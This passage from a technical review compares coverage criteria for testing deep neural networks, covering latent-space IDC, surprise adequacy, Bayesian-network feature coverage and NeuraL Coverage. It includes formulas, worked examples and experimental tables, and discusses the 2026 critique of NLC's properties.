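The alternative is to measure coverage over features that people name. Anyone can understand and correct a gap such as "no thick, left-slanting sevens". But somebody has to choose the features and find a way to measure each one. Dola argues in her thesis that methods that can't learn features automatically are costly and infeasible for complex datasets.

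Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, combined the two approaches on MNIST. They described each image by three named factors (the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, and the image's average brightness in four levels) and one learned factor. For the learned factor, they encoded the images with a plain autoencoder, reduced the encodings to two dimensions with PCA, and divided the plane into 25 squares.

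They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. To compare two datasets $A$ and $B$, they computed the share of $A$'s value pairs that are absent from $B$:

$$\frac{|A_2 \setminus B_2|}{|A_2|}$$

Here $A_2$ and $B_2$ are the sets of pairs that occur in each dataset. Unlike total t-way coverage, this measure doesn't require a list of all possible pairs.

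| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The third column rises steadily as accuracy falls. In initial experiments without the learned factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. The named factors hardly change when a digit rotates, so coverage measured with them alone could not reflect rotation, the only property the experiment varied, just as it could not reflect any other property the list omits.

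The correlation is modest evidence because it is based on seven points from a single kind of change. The number of pairs that were new to the network, shown in the last column, has no steady trend.

Comparing individual images gives more convincing evidence. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 18% of the images with at least one new pair and 49% of the others. At 15 degrees, it correctly classified 81% and 96%. Cody and colleagues then used only the learned regions, treating an image as new if its region contained any image with a new pair. The gap at 45 degrees narrowed, with 39% of the new images and 55% of the others classified correctly, and at 90 degrees accuracy was slightly higher on the new images. The learned factor was needed to detect rotation, but the named factors helped identify the difficult images.

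One of those named factors was the correct digit, so this method can't rank unlabelled images. The digit also determines the loop factor, so some combinations of the two are impossible and the loop factor adds little information.

DeepHyperion generates tests by searching a map whose axes are named features chosen by people. In each cell, it looks for inputs that come close to making the network fail, so the tester can see which combinations of features cause problems. Dola and colleagues note that, unlike IDC, DeepHyperion needs human expertise to identify the features.

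Written requirements can also supply the names. In RBT4DNN (2025), each requirement pairs a condition on the image with a condition on the network's answer. A text-to-image model generates images that meet the first condition, and the network passes if its answer meets the second. The requirement gives the reason for each test and, unlike a combination of latent intervals, specifies what the network should do. However, it can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to mention.

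Named features could also help describe the gaps found with learned features. A tester could decode many images from a missing latent triple, measure their slant, brightness and other named properties, and see which properties differ from those of the images in the suite. If none differ, the gap might reflect either an unnamed feature or a meaningless combination of axes, and a person would have to look at the images to decide.

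### Beyond small images

Most of the IDC experiments use images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Dola and colleagues shrank even the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 to speed up VAE training. The three networks under test took images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each pixel in the VAE's input covered the same area as 49 pixels in theirs. A small object or a fine texture could therefore change a network's output without affecting the coverage score.

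The ImageNet experiment therefore shows that the computation works with a varied dataset, but not that the VAE's 33 usable dimensions capture the features the networks depend on. It also used only one VAE, so it didn't repeat the four-VAE comparison on ImageNet.

Of the studies discussed here, the 2021 experiment by Byun and colleagues with Udacity's dashboard images is the most relevant to driving, but it used seven latent dimensions, which can represent little of the detail in a road scene. Dola and colleagues say others should repeat their study on text classification and on regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a category.

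More detailed images may need many more latent dimensions. With 1,000 usable dimensions and 20 intervals each, there would be about 1.3 trillion triples. Recording whether each had occurred would take 166 gigabytes at one bit per triple. Counting took 30 seconds for 10,000 tests with the 63-dimensional VAE, and would take about 35 hours with 1,000 dimensions if the time grew in proportion to the number of sets of three dimensions.

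Sampling would avoid most of this computation. When no combinations are excluded, the total score is the average of the scores for all sets of three dimensions, so a tester could estimate it from a few thousand randomly chosen sets. Training a VAE that represents small but important details is harder. Its reconstruction error sums differences over all pixels, so a distant pedestrian who occupies only a few pixels contributes very little, and the VAE may not give the pedestrian a usable dimension.

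## How do criteria computed inside the tested network compare?

A tester who uses IDC must train a VAE to get a list of features. The network under test has already learned features from the same data, and several coverage criteria use those instead, comparing the network's responses to the tests with its responses to the training data. Most of these criteria need the neurons' outputs but not the weights. Guo and colleagues call such criteria gray-box, and 73.4% of the criteria in their 2025 survey are of this kind.

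### Surprise coverage

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) measures a test's surprise, which is how far the network's response to the test departs from its responses to the training data. The paper represents each response by its activation trace, the list of outputs of the neurons under study, and defines surprise in two ways.

Likelihood-based surprise depends on how many training traces lie near the new one. The tester places a small bell curve $K$ around each of the $n$ training traces, averages their heights at the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm:

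$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i))\right)$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the trace of the test $x$, and the $x_i$ are training inputs. To save time, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use one layer and drop neurons whose output hardly varies. For classifiers, they compare a test only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class, because an image can look ordinary compared with the whole training set and still be an odd example of the digit 8.

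Distance-based surprise applies only to classifiers. The tester finds $x_a$, the training input with the nearest trace in the class the network predicts for $x$. The tester then finds $x_b$, the input from any other class whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$. The surprise is the ratio of the two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\rVert}$$

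To turn either measure into a coverage criterion, the tester chooses an upper bound $U$ and divides the range from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test:

$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{\, i : \mathrm{SA}(x) \in \left(U\tfrac{i-1}{n},\, U\tfrac{i}{n}\right] \text{ for some } x \in T \right\}\right|$$

where SA stands for either kind of surprise.

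Suppose a layer has two neurons, class A has a single training trace at (0, 0), and class B has one at (4, 0). The upper bound is 2 and there are four buckets, each 0.5 wide. The network assigns all four tests in the table to class A.

| Trace of the test | Distance to class A | Surprise | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | first |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0.75 | second |
| (0, −3) | 3 | 0.75 | second, already covered |
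| (0, 10) | 10 | 2.5 | none, above the bound |

The suite covers two of the four buckets, or 50%. The third test adds no coverage, even though its output from the second neuron is the opposite of the second test's, because surprise coverage measures how far a test is from the training data but not in which direction. If the tester doubles the upper bound and keeps the bucket width, the fourth test counts too, but the score falls to 3/8, or 37.5%.

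Unlike IDC, surprise coverage counts unusual inputs toward coverage. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023) treats an input's "out-of-distribution-ness" as its adequacy for testing. An unusual image can therefore fill an upper bucket of surprise coverage, while IDC's filter would discard it before counting.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced the upper bound on surprise because an input can be arbitrarily surprising and also irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. But the bound filters out invalid inputs poorly because it depends on the network's own responses. If a picture of a shoe activates a digit classifier much as its training digits do, the picture's surprise is low and it counts as an ordinary digit.

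Noisy copies of a few images can also increase coverage more than a large set of real images. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues counted how many buckets of distance-based surprise were added to those of the training data by the 10,000 real test images, and by 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of those images. With buckets 0.1 wide, the real images added 146, 253 and 148 buckets for three networks, while the noisy copies added 307, 565 and 460, respectively.

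The evidence for surprise is stronger when it is used to rank individual inputs. In the 2018 study, a simple classifier trained on surprise values separated adversarial examples from ordinary images with an AUROC of up to 1 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. The 2023 study found that an input's surprise can reliably predict whether the network handles it correctly. Surprise coverage discards much of this information, because a bucket counts as covered whether it contains one test or a hundred, and buckets of easy and hard images count equally. This may be why surprise coverage had almost no relation to the number of faults in suites of equal size.

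### Hidden features in a Bayesian network

A tester can't tell from an empty surprise bucket which feature is missing. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) develops a criterion that is closer to IDC because it divides learned features into intervals, but it takes those features from the layers of the tested network.

1. Run the training data through the network and record the outputs of each chosen layer.
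2. Reduce each layer's outputs to a few hidden features, using PCA or a related method.
3. Divide the range of each feature into intervals.
4. Link every feature in one layer to every feature in the next. The result is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each feature has a table of probabilities that depend on the features before it.
5. Fill in the tables from the test suite.

Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals that the suite reaches with at least a small probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over all features. A second score, feature-dependence coverage, is computed over each interval together with the combinations of intervals in the previous layer.

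In an example by Berthier and colleagues, every feature has two intervals and every layer has two features, so each feature after the first layer has 2 × 4 = 8 entries to cover. The tests cover all 8 entries for two of these features and 7 for the other two. Feature coverage is therefore 100%, but dependence coverage is 15/16, or about 94%. Dependence coverage reflects missing interactions, much as IDC's triples do, but between features in consecutive layers.

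The number of entries grows exponentially with the number of features in the previous layer, so the method works only with a few features per layer. Berthier and colleagues tested it on two small MNIST networks with an extended version of DeepConcolic, in runs of up to 100 rounds of test generation. For feature coverage, between 10% and 60% of the rounds produced a new test, and the score rose in steps separated by long plateaus. They found most of their adversarial examples when they added intervals outside the range of the training data. Only unusual inputs reach these intervals, as with neuron boundary coverage.

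*DeepCT*, the method in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018), counts t-way combinations of on/off neuron states within a layer, without feature extraction. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 1.3 billion 3-way combinations, compared with 672,000 for IDC with nine latent dimensions and 20 intervals per dimension.

### NeuraL Coverage

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* introduced NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which has no intervals or buckets at all. Yuan and colleagues published it at the 2023 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They argue that a neuron below its threshold still affects the prediction, and that the neurons in a layer work together, so counting them one by one as on or off gives a misleading picture. In their view, a coverage criterion should meet eight requirements:

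1. describe the continuous outputs of neurons precisely;
2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
4. take account of how dense that distribution is in different regions;
5. allow the use of knowledge from the training data;
6. run as matrix operations, which modern hardware does quickly;
7. update cheaply when new tests arrive;
8. have no settings for the user to choose.

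NLC's designers judged that it meets all eight requirements on their list and that none of twelve earlier criteria does. This isn't independent evidence for NLC, because they drew up the list to motivate its design.

NLC measures how widely a layer's outputs spread. For neurons $i$ and $j$ with outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$, the covariance over the test suite is

$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

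It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. A layer with $m$ neurons has an $m \times m$ matrix of these values. NLC averages their absolute values within each layer and adds up the layers:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\varsigma_{ij}^{(l)}\right|$$

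Yuan and colleagues first used NLC in the comparison described earlier, between real test data and altered copies of 100 examples (scrambled texts or noisy images). They expected the real data to score highest, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one. NLC produced this order for all six image classifiers and for the text classifier, while the larger set of copies scored highest under most earlier criteria. The table shows how much each set added to the NLC of the training data in four of these cases.

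| Data and network | Real tests | Copies, ten times as many | Copies, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 403.95 | 0.004 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 6,006 | 113 | 11 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 1,280 | 133 | 11 |

They then used each criterion to guide a test generator, which ran for 10,000 rounds or six hours. The generator started from 1,000 images, applied changes such as rotation, blur and brightness, and kept a new image only if it raised the criterion's score. The table shows how many kept images made ResNet50 fail, along with their Fréchet Inception Distance, which is higher for less natural images.

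| Guide | CIFAR-10: failures / kept | Distance | ImageNet: failures / kept | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 186 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 132 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 177 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 99 |
| Boundary | 8 / 10 | 415 | 5 / 6 | 368 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 73 / 93 | 351 | 7,246 / 10,000 | 100 |
| Distance-based surprise | 743 / 889 | 235 | 24 / 31 | 279 |
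| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 168 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 99 |

Testing with NLC produced many more failures than random changes did. If anything, the comparison favoured the random images, because they skipped a check that limited how much an image could change.

The evidence on naturalness is weaker because the Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small samples, and some criteria kept very few images. Likelihood-based surprise had a distance of 351 with 93 images on CIFAR-10, but with 10,000 images on ImageNet its distance was nearly the same as NLC's. Speed also affected the results, since distance-based surprise is so slow to compute that the generator could try only a few changes in six hours.

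### The 2026 critique of NLC

At ICSE 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that NLC is not a proper coverage criterion. Two of the five researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped create surprise coverage, which Yuan and colleagues had ranked below NLC. But most of the objections are easy to check, and Kim and colleagues consider the test-generation experiment properly designed.

Their first objection is that NLC can fall when a suite grows. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to

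$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

although the larger suite still contains everything in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues noticed this problem and dealt with it by updating the score only when it rises. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the rule discards the other two tests and the score is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, with all four tests included. The rule doesn't fully prevent the original problem either, since the four tests in this order score less than +10 and −10 alone.

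To see how much order matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled whole test sets 20 times. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Gaps of this size wouldn't outweigh the large differences between real tests and noisy copies, but they could reverse the ranking of two similar suites.

NLC also has no upper limit. The same CIFAR-10 test images added 1.03 to the score of one network and 403.95 to that of another, and a developer can't tell from either number how much testing remains. Yuan and colleagues chose not to set a maximum, partly because nobody can rule out further mispredictions. They recommend raising NLC as far as possible and suggest that exploration is nearly complete when the variance stops rising. Their own experiment gives little support for using this as a stopping rule, because in each of its 10,000 rounds, on both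 datasets, the generator found an image that raised NLC.

The criticism of criteria that have a maximum is also fair. At a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring ResNet50 to 100% neuron coverage. After that, the score can't guide further testing, even though many combinations of neuron outputs remain untried.

#### What the sum leaves out

Kim and colleagues also object that the sum of absolute covariances can give different patterns of correlation the same score. They give two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons. In one, the first neuron correlates with the second and the second with the third. In the other, only the first and third correlate, but more strongly. Both matrices have the same NLC. The sum also counts every covariance twice, because the matrix contains each pair of neurons in both orders.

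In a smaller example, two tests give a pair of neurons the outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). All four entries of the covariance matrix are 1, so the layer scores 4/4 = 1. Two more tests, with outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), would complete the four possible sign combinations and raise a 2-way count from 50% to 100%. But they would also reduce the covariance between the neurons to 0 and the layer's score to 2/4 = 0.5. NLC's update rule keeps the score at 1 by discarding these two tests, although they contain the missing combinations.

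Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs occupy. In the example, the determinant correctly rises from 0 to 1. But it has a drawback similar to geometric diversity's. If one neuron in a layer never changes its output, the determinant is zero for every suite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant is also slower to compute and wouldn't solve the problems of falling scores and missing limits.

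They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total NLC in every case they examined. In a classifier, this layer outputs the class scores, so NLC mostly measures how much those scores vary. Reporting each layer separately would avoid this, but then one suite could score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, leaving no overall ranking.

#### Which suite should score higher?

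The last objection is to the assumption that real test images must score higher than noisy copies of 100 images because the real ones are more diverse. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of images to copy matters a lot. The difference between the average pattern of neuron activity and that of the full CIFAR-10 test set was about 190 times as large when all 100 originals came from one cluster of similar images as when they were chosen at random.

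This is a useful counterexample, but it doesn't show that the copies are as good as the full test set, because two suites can have the same average activity even if one lacks many kinds of image.

Yuan and colleagues also assumed that 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the prediction should score lower than 10,000 ordinary test images. The experiment with deliberately altered networks described earlier undermines this assumption, although the perturbed images led by only two networks, too few to establish that they are better tests.

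### Checking IDC against the same properties

According to the review, a coverage criterion's score should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum. IDC has all three properties as long as the tester keeps the same VAE, filter and settings. Each accepted test then contributes a fixed set of combinations, and the score counts the different combinations across all accepted tests. Adding a test can't remove a combination, and reordering the tests doesn't change the count. The denominator is also fixed, so the score can't exceed 100%.

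| Criterion | Never falls | Independent of order | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | yes | yes | 100% |
| Surprise coverage | yes | yes | 100%, once the user sets a bound |
| Bayesian-network feature coverage | not always | yes | 100% |
| NLC, original formula | no | yes | none |
| NLC, updated only on increases | only if new tests come last | no | none |
| IDC | yes | yes | 100% |

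The highest achievable IDC score can be below 100% and is usually unknown, because some combinations may be unreachable. For the Fashion-MNIST VAE, it was about 91%. The filter can also pass an image close to the cut-off on one run and fail it on the next, because likelihood regret estimates probabilities from random samples. Fixing the random numbers for each image would prevent this.

The Bayesian-network score can fall when tests are added because it depends on how often the suite reaches each interval. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and one test in a suite of 100 lands in an interval, that interval counts as covered. Adding 100 tests that land elsewhere drops the frequency to 0.5%, and the interval no longer counts. A very small $\varepsilon$ prevents this for feature coverage, but dependence coverage can still fall because it treats the entries of any interval the suite hasn't reached as covered.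 The first test to reach such an interval can reveal several missing entries at once and lower the score.

These properties are minimum requirements, and they give IDC no advantage over the older criteria. Neuron coverage has all three, even though it is only weakly related to faults. NLC lacks at least two of them in either version, yet it guided the test generator to more failures than any other criterion in the table. A generator only needs a score that helps it find useful new images, but a tester deciding when to stop needs a stable scale with a maximum.

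### One score per dataset or one per network

IDC gives a test suite the same score for every network trained on the same data, including a network with a serious bug. A version that filters with ODIN is an exception, because ODIN depends on a classifier. With other versions, a team can compute IDC before training the network it wants to test, and the score remains valid after retraining. But IDC can't show that a new version of the network responds differently to the old tests.

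Surprise coverage, the Bayesian-network scores and NLC all depend on the network being tested, so they are sensitive to small differences that matter to one network and not to another. For example, an adversarial change to a few pixels may alter the activations enough to change the prediction but leave the image in the same latent intervals, so IDC does not increase.

Criteria computed inside the tested network can undervalue tests that reveal its faults. Suppose a network has learned to ignore the short stroke that distinguishes some 7s from 1s. It then produces nearly the same activations for both digits and classifies both as 1. A criterion computed from those activations counts the 7 as a repeat of the 1, even though the 7 reveals the fault. A VAE trained on the same images may place the two digits in different intervals, and IDC then counts both toward coverage.

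The criteria also differ greatly in computing time. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet50, Yuan and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds to compute NLC, 37 seconds for likelihood-based surprise coverage and 433 seconds for the distance-based version. IDC took three hours for the same number of images on different hardware, and almost all of that time went into the filter. A tester would also need the filter to exclude out-of-distribution images from surprise coverage or NLC in the same way.
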